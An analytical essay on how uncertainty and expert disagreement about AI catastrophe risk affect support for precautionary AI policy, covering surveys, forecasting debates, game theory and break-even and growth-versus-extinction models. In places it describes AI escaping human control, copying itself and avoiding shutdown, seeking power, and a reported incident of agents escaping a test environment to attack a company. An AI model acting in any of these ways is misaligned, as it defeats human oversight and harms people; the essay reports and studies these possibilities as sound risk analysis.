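# How Uncertainty about AI Risk Affects Support for Precautionary Policy

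## Kinds of uncertainty, kinds of precaution and kinds of support

Governments and companies are deciding how far to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) while the people who advise them disagree about how dangerous it is. Some specialists think advanced AI will probably escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. Others put the chance of that close to zero, and the estimates in between differ by factors of a hundred or more. Whoever is right, a restriction immediately delays products and reduces revenue, and it may let a rival country pull ahead.

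In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind software engineer who backs the bill called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The article also describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

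The bill is an example of precautionary policy, which accepts a cost now to reduce a harm that nobody has shown to be coming. Such a policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above the policy's break-even probability, the point at which its expected benefit equals its cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. Its break-even probability is 1 percent, so someone who puts the danger at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent should both support the rule. Their disagreement matters for more expensive rules, whose break-even probability falls between 2 and 40 percent.

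### Not knowing the odds

In everyday speech, "AI risk" covers any danger from AI. Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly, for situations where the probabilities of the outcomes are known or agreed. For example, a bank faces risk in this sense when its AI system screens a new payment, if the bank has found that the system wrongly refused three in every thousand of the previous ten million.

Ambiguity means that the probabilities themselves are unknown. The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a second holds 50 of each. Ellsberg found that when drawing a red ball wins $100, most people prefer to draw from the second urn. Most still prefer it when the prize is for a black ball instead.

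No set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring the second urn for red implies that red is likelier there, so the chance of red in the first urn must be below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. But every ball in the first urn is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one. People who choose this way are reacting to the missing information. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described many of them as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates implied. One way to model this is to take a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. If a regulator's best estimate of the chance of a disaster is 2 percent, the worst plausible figure is 20 percent, and the regulator gives the two equal weight, he or she will act as though the chance were 11 percent.

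Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical bets to colleagues and seminar audiences, many of them leading economists. A minority preferred the urn with the unknown mixture, and he thought their choice no less reasonable than the majority's. So ambiguity does not necessarily make everyone more cautious.

An AI laboratory that is about to give a new kind of agent access to the open internet may face ambiguity without disagreement. Its evaluators might all say that the chance of a serious break-in is somewhere between 1 and 20 percent, and that none of their evidence narrows the range.

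Expert disagreement means that experts give different probabilities for the same event, whether or not each is confident. Suppose one evaluator says 1 percent and another says 20 percent, and both are quite sure. A minister who decides to believe the first evaluator has a single probability to work with and faces no ambiguity, even though the experts still disagree. The disagreement does create ambiguity for a minister who cannot choose between them.

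*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether decision-makers respond differently when advisers agree on an imprecise estimate than when they give precise estimates that conflict. Professional insurers in the United States priced cover for homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with advice from two risk-modelling firms. In one version, both firms put the yearly chance of damage at 1 percent. In another, both gave a range from 0.5 to 2 percent. In the last, one firm estimated 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent.

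For a one-year contract, insurers asked 25 to 30 percent more when the probability was ambiguous, a term that in this study includes conflicting advice. Simple averaging could explain much of that increase, since the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would already raise the price by a quarter. The average is the same in both ambiguous versions, so comparing them is more informative. Compared with shared vagueness, conflicting advice raised the price by 8.5 percent for floods and 13.9 percent for hurricanes, but lowered it by 8.3 percent for house fires. Disagreement thus seems to have an effect of its own, though the direction varied by hazard. Cabantous and colleagues had predicted that insurers would blame conflicting figures on an incompetent adviser and shared vagueness on a hard problem.

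If listeners take disagreement as a sign of incompetence, it makes sense for advocates to tell them how much experts agree. A consensus message does this by stating what share of experts agree on a claim.

### Not knowing the damage, and not knowing the trigger

The distinctions so far concern how well anyone knows a probability. What the uncertainty is about also matters. Impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad a catastrophe would be, and threshold uncertainty means not knowing how much activity would trigger one.

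Suppose engineers agree that connecting a particular AI system to the controls of a regional power grid will cause a blackout, but they don't know whether it would last hours or weeks. They know the trigger, so they face only impact uncertainty. Now suppose everyone agrees that an AI system able to redesign itself would escape human control, and agrees on how terrible that would be, but nobody knows how much more computing power it would take to build one. In this case, only the trigger is uncertain.

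In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used a laboratory experiment to separate uncertainty about the size of a loss from uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it. Groups of ten students bought poker chips for a common pool, and everyone lost money if the pool fell short of the threshold. In one version, the threshold was fixed at 150 chips and a spinning wheel set each player's loss, from €10 to €20. In another, the loss was fixed at €15 and the wheel set the threshold, from 100 to 200 chips. Climate negotiations prompted the study, but the students heard nothing about climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg apply the results to other dangerous thresholds, such as the amount of debris that would make an orbit unusable.

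The students knew the range on the wheel and could see that every value was equally likely. They faced threshold uncertainty with known odds, or risk in the narrow sense. With AI, the threshold may be uncertain and the odds of each possible value unknown, with experts disagreeing about both. An experiment of this design isolates uncertainty about the threshold and leaves out unknown odds and expert disagreement.

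### Precaution, from cheap to dear

The main proposals for restricting AI can be put in a rough order of cost.

| Policy | What it demands | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report their tests, incidents and planned releases | Developers, in staff time and lost secrecy |
| Outside audits | Independent inspectors examine models and security | Developers, with small firms paying most relative to their income |
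| Licensing | No deployment without official approval | Developers, who wait; customers, who wait with them; taxpayers, who fund the agency |
| Conditional pause | Development stops if a specified sign of danger appears | Developers pay for monitoring; investors and customers lose only if the sign appears |
| Moratorium | Development above some level stops now | Developers, investors and chip makers at once; later, everyone who would have used the products |
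| International treaty | Many states accept limits and check on one another | All of these groups in every member state, and governments, which give up secrecy and perhaps military advantage |

American policymakers put forward both light and demanding precautions in 2026. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This is close to a disclosure policy, and companies that find it too burdensome can decline. The Sanders–Casar bill combines several of the more demanding policies. It would require federal approval before deployment, halt advanced development in the meantime, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)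 lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies.

A conditional policy is a restriction agreed in advance that takes effect only if a specified sign of danger appears. The bill's pause is not conditional in this sense, because it would begin at once and lift when the new agency had its rules and review process in place. Sanders' office has cited statements by AI companies that they would halt development if their systems became hard to operate safely. Those statements are closer to conditional policies, though nobody can enforce them.

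The order in the table is rough. Licensing amounts to a moratorium if the office refuses every application, and a conditional pause that is never triggered may cause smaller losses than a year of audits. The treaty comes last because it spreads the losses over the most people. Any single country could still lose less under the treaty than by stopping alone, since its rivals would stop too.

Arguments for all these policies draw on the precautionary principle, which grew out of cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm that came too late. The principle has no agreed wording, but its weak form holds that lack of certainty is no reason to wait. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, applies this form to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and limits it to "cost-effective" measures. The weak form leaves the choice of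 policy open, so someone could accept it and want only disclosure.

The strong form holds that the developer must prove safety. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, rather than on the public. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the developer must show safety to a set standard, not with absolute certainty. Otherwise, an opponent would have to show danger to a set standard. Shifting the burden also gives developers more reason to look for evidence, since a company that needs approval has to investigate its product, whereas one that may sell until someone proves harm has little motive to do so.

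Licensing puts the strong form into practice. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill goes further, because no proof of safety would lift it. Usage varies, however. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* describes the strong version as ignoring the costs of prevention, which is a different and more extreme idea. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, reports that most experts do not think the principle requires bans or a reversed burden of proof. Critics object that the principle is too vague to guide decisions, or that it would paralyse all decision-making.

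### What counts as support

A person can support one of these policies in at least three senses. The first is stated support, which means agreeing with the policy in a survey, where the respondent gives up nothing by agreeing. The second is more demanding and requires a willingness to make sacrifices, so that the respondent would still want the policy if it meant higher prices, delayed medicines or a smaller pension fund. The third is support that determines which candidate a person backs, or where a donor or company sends funds.

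None of these kinds of support guarantees the next. A voter may accept the cost of a moratorium and still choose a candidate because of taxes. Companies and states show the same gaps. For example, a chief executive can praise regulation in a speech and pay lobbyists to stop it. Public choice, the study of politics that treats voters, officials and interest groups as responding to their own incentives, is largely about the gap between what people favour and what they will work for.

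Some cases fall in between. An OpenAI safety researcher endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt much of his employer's business. This was only a statement, but he risked more by making it than he would have by answering a pollster.

### When restraint depends on what others do

A company or state's willingness to make sacrifices also depends on its rivals. We can illustrate the possibilities with two simple games. In each, countries A and B choose either to restrain AI development or to race ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher payoffs are better.

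A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off cooperating.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Promises to restrain do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

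A coordination game is a game in which each player wants to cooperate provided the others do.

| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff to a lone racer has changed, from 4 to 2. A now prefers to do whatever it expects B to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the problem is one of trust. Talking can solve it, since neither side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

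A catastrophe with a known threshold could bring the lone racer's payoff down from 4 to 2. If both countries know exactly where the threshold is, and know that either of them would cross it by racing alone, the lone racer brings the disaster on itself as well. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, adds that the benefit of avoiding the catastrophe has to be large relative to the cost. If the threshold could be anywhere, a country can reason that its own extra step will probably make no difference, and the lone racer's payoff rises back towards 4.

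The kind of uncertainty can therefore change which game the players are in, and it may not affect every kind of support in the same way. When Barrett and Dannenberg's students did not know the threshold, they proposed larger contributions for the group than students who knew it, but then contributed less than those students. Their support for precaution would have looked strong if measured by their proposals and weak if measured by their contributions. We therefore need to ask of the evidence on AI which kind of uncertainty changes which kind of support, and in which direction.

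## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and why debate has not closed the gap

AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who publish AI research about how dangerous they think the technology is. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the mean was 18 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more.

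Some prominent researchers are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award, who thinks it is effectively zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental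 and physical tasks, the figure is 10 percent. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, because they expect different rates of progress.

The 10 percent figure appears in both surveys by coincidence, since they covered different events. If AI took control of the world and killed nobody, that would count under the AI Impacts question but not the panel's. Only the panel's question would count an AI-designed plague that killed a fifth of humanity if the rest recovered.

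The panel also considered smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. In an earlier tournament the institute ran in 2022, by contrast, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 3 percent for the median AI expert. So superforecasters who consider extinction very unlikely may still consider a smaller disaster likely.

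AI Impacts' previous survey, now mainly useful for comparison, questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One version of its question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused this question, gives the 2023 median as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers. By the end of 2024 the median had doubled but the mean had hardly changed. Researchers in the middle of the range may have become more worried, but the change could also reflect different people answering each time.

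None of these figures is very reliable. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also describes how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In 2023, the median date for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person differed by more than 69 years from the median date for the full automation of labour. The difference in meaning alone can't easily explain so wide a gap.

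### Two months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. This suggests that a lack of discussion may not fully explain the disagreement. Critics replied that AI was one topic among many in the tournament, and that some participants had hardly encountered the arguments before.

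The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

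Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The other eleven, the concerned participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them as people who could present the concerned view well. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

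They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Camp | Median, before and after | Mean, before and after | Range, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10%, 0.12% | 0.54%, 0.46% | 0.0000001–3%, 0.0001–2% |
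| Concerned | 25%, 20% | 28.4%, 23.8% | 4–65%, 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 170 times at the end. Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

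Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both camps what could change their minds. Each camp proposed cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100. The organisers weighted the size of each shift by the probability of the event that would cause it, because a shocking event makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a certain reassuring discovery has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030. The forecast will fall to 6.2 percent if the discovery arrives and rise to 29.7 percent if it does not. The weighted average is still 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it has to be, since anyone who expects their forecast to fall should lower it now. The question is more useful the further the forecast would move in either direction. By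 the organisers' measure, this example is 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the participants in each camp found a question this informative.

The answer to a question can change one person's view without reducing the disagreement between two people, so the organisers also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and concerned participants would become less worried if it were no. Yet for the median pair, learning the answer would cut the expected gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or about 5 percent.

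One reason for this poor result is that the two camps found different questions informative. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. But both camps found it very informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects trust in those peers' reasoning more than a wish to conform.

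Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The camps nearly agreed on the probability of a broader list of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, but the sceptics also thought that killing every last human would be difficult and that societies would respond to the danger.

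The camps behind these forecasts had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent needs a longer argument, whether or not they like such arguments. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy. The institute's questions for future research include whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects.

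Experts in other fields can be similarly stubborn. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported that no one's had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scholars could run a study together to learn when each side's theory holds, but the AI camps could not do this for an event in 2100.

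The 22 participants' forecasts are also more than three years old. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and Smartmania reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The institute's 2026 panel finished answering a month earlier, so its forecasts do not reflect the attack either.

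### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Many people in AI safety think their critics simply don't know the field. Field tested this idea on 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who were about a tenth of the people invited. They rated how well they knew several safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Some 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives the 21 percent as everyone who had heard of it, which contradicts its own table.)

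Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

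But the link could easily run the other way, because someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which unworried people would have had little reason to apply for. These researchers made up only 9 percent of respondents, but their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people with such distinctive answers could produce much of a weak correlation. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

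In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages, three of which were warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, and 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

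The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, at least about superforecasters. Its sceptics spent weeks on the subject and could summarise the concerned camp's arguments well, and their median risk estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. But the organisers had picked them because they were still sceptical after the earlier tournament, so an ordinary machine-learning researcher who has never heard the arguments might be easier to persuade.

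### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The case runs roughly as follows:

1. A government should impose heavy costs only on grounds that people who disagree can check.
2. People can check a probability against the frequency of similar past events, against a well-tested theory, or against the forecaster's record.
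3. For human extinction through AI, there are no similar events, no well-tested theory and no forecasters with a relevant record.
4. So governments should not base costly AI policies on these probabilities.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove, or else they resemble religious arguments. Her demand is similar to the one in the opening premise.

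Ezra Karger, who helped run the adversarial collaboration, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A legislator who votes against a moratorium because extinction seems far-fetched has also made a forecast, but one that nobody can check. This reply works against anyone who assumes that leaving AI unrestricted requires no estimate of the risk. It is weaker against someone who thinks a government needs a better reason to forbid an activity than to allow it, because that view concerns the burden of proof, not forecasting.

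The premise about how people can check a probability assumes that experts have to give a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disputes that assumption. It gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and someone who reports both figures states exactly what they know. CSET agrees with the critics that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty in AI risk, but recommends a kind of mathematics that preserves the range. A minister would then know how ambiguous the risk is, but would still need a rule for acting on the range.

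The critics are mostly right about track records. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. They cite one study in which experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some slow-moving political questions, though much less accurately than over short periods. The cruxes will give both camps a partial track record in 2030. The institute leaves open whether the more accurate camp's forecasts for 2100 should then get more weight.

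Even if all the premises are true, the argument doesn't show that the danger is small, because an unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay raised another problem with taking comfort from low numbers, which is that some forecasters may expect governments to prevent the disaster. Three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts for nearly this reason. If a government then cited the lower forecasts as grounds for doing nothing, it would remove one of the reasons they were low. For policy, it would be more useful to ask how likely a catastrophe is with a given restriction and without it.

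### Whether disagreement about risk becomes disagreement about policy

Few surveys have asked the same experts about both AI risk and their support for precaution. One exception is Field's survey, which asked when humanity should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, with options from never to as fast as possible. Respondents who took the risk more seriously wanted to wait longer, and this was among the strongest correlations in the survey. Disagreement about risk therefore seems to carry over into stated support for precaution.

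In one survey of experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Those people could consistently support safety research and oppose a pause in AI development.

One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response to a 1% chance" of 60 percent of humanity dying and a 25 percent chance. That is wrong for any policy that would be worth adopting at 25 percent but not at 1 percent. The case for a policy also depends on which catastrophe it would prevent. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, about eight times the figure for an existential catastrophe,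 so a policy that is not justified by the risk of existential catastrophe might still be justified by the risk of mass death.

In a newer poll, from October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping such development. Without a breakdown of individual answers, we cannot tell whether the researchers who saw the danger were also the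 ones who wanted to slow down. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which is compatible with wanting it to arrive later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 50 percent that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This was a prediction about what governments would do, so it doesn't show whether the panellists favoured such a restriction.

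People who agree that the risk is high can also disagree about what to do. Smartmania describes interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and stays because he believes his work reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about one half and says companies could stop without waiting for their rivals.

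## How much cost a contested risk can justify

Two people who agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can still disagree about a moratorium, because the case for one also depends on what it would cost and how much it would reduce the danger. The relationship between these quantities is easiest to see for a single decision-maker who controls all AI development, has no rivals and faces no election.

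### The break-even probability

Few restrictions would remove a danger entirely. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and has probability p, and a restriction costs C and removes a fraction r of that probability. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the decision-maker pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L. The restriction therefore saves r × p × L, and it is worth having when

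p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a restriction costing 1 unit would halve its probability, the break-even probability is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent expects the restriction to save 5 units, more than it costs, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent expects it to save only 0.05 units and should oppose it.

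Effectiveness matters as much as cost. If the same restriction removed only a tenth of the danger, its break-even probability would be 10 percent, so someone quite worried about AI could reasonably oppose a pause they expect to achieve little. An audit that removed a tenth of the danger but cost only a hundredth of a unit would have a break-even probability of 0.1 percent, low enough for many sceptics to accept.

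### Combining estimates that differ a hundredfold

Suppose half the experts say 0.1 percent, half say 10 percent, and the decision-maker cannot tell which half is right. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent, so the restriction passes.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10 percent is 1 to 9 and 0.1 percent is 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 95, a probability of about 1 percent, so the restriction fails. The experts' estimates, the danger and the price are the same as before, so the different result comes entirely from how the estimates are combined.

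The same problem arises with real forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' final medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Their arithmetic mean is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7 percent.

The arithmetic mean follows from treating the dispute as uncertainty about whom to believe. If each camp has an even chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is half of 10 percent plus half of 0.1 percent. The average rises above 2 percent if the decision-maker gives the pessimists even slightly more than a 19 percent chance of being right.

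However, the arithmetic mean barely changes when the optimists become more confident. If they lowered their estimate a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 0.0001 percent, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.05 to 5.00 percent, while the geometric mean would fall from 1 to 0.03 percent. But one confident optimist can have too much influence on the geometric mean. If a single expert says the probability is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, however many others disagree.

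An advantage of the geometric mean is that the decision-maker gets the same result whether they combine the experts' estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is four times as likely if the danger is real. Every expert should then multiply their odds by four, which also multiplies the geometric mean of the odds by four. By contrast, the arithmetic mean gives 17.5 percent if the decision-maker combines the estimates before the test and 15.6 percent if they do so afterward. The gap disappears if, after the test, the decision-maker also gives more weight to the pessimists, who had thought such a result more likely.

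The arithmetic mean seems to suit disputes between rival theories, only one of which can be right, while the geometric mean suits experts who each interpret the same evidence with some error. The AI dispute looks more like the first kind, since the camps start from different assumptions about how the world changes. But equal weights are hard to defend with either mean. Half of the participants in the adversarial collaboration were sceptics because the organisers invited equal numbers, so the even split is not evidence that sceptics have a 50 percent chance of being right.

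### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use the AI. If the chance is 2 percent, the equivalent loss rises to 12 percent, and society should shut the AI down immediately. The break-even probability is about 1.7 percent a year.

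Even if the risk of extinction is only 1 percent a year, society should eventually stop running the AI, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra consumption. How soon depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At two, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones calculates that with a coefficient of one, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction would be one in three. With a coefficient of two, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

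Jones also considers a danger that arises only once, when society first adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept, assuming that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
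| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, even unlimited consumption can justify only a slightly larger risk of extinction than 10 percent growth can. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. Someone with a risk aversion coefficient of two who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent should therefore reject an AI that would only make people richer, but accept one that would also halve the death rate.

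Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. When Jones gives future years more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of two, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because everyone in that future would live longer.

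Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption and should therefore accept larger gambles than rich people. He leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include that possibility, along with economic growth that does not depend on deploying AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, recommend far more caution. In one of their scenarios, AI takes over society's most important decisions and then either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) The limit is 45 percent if risk aversion is 1 and about 0.001 percent if it is 2.

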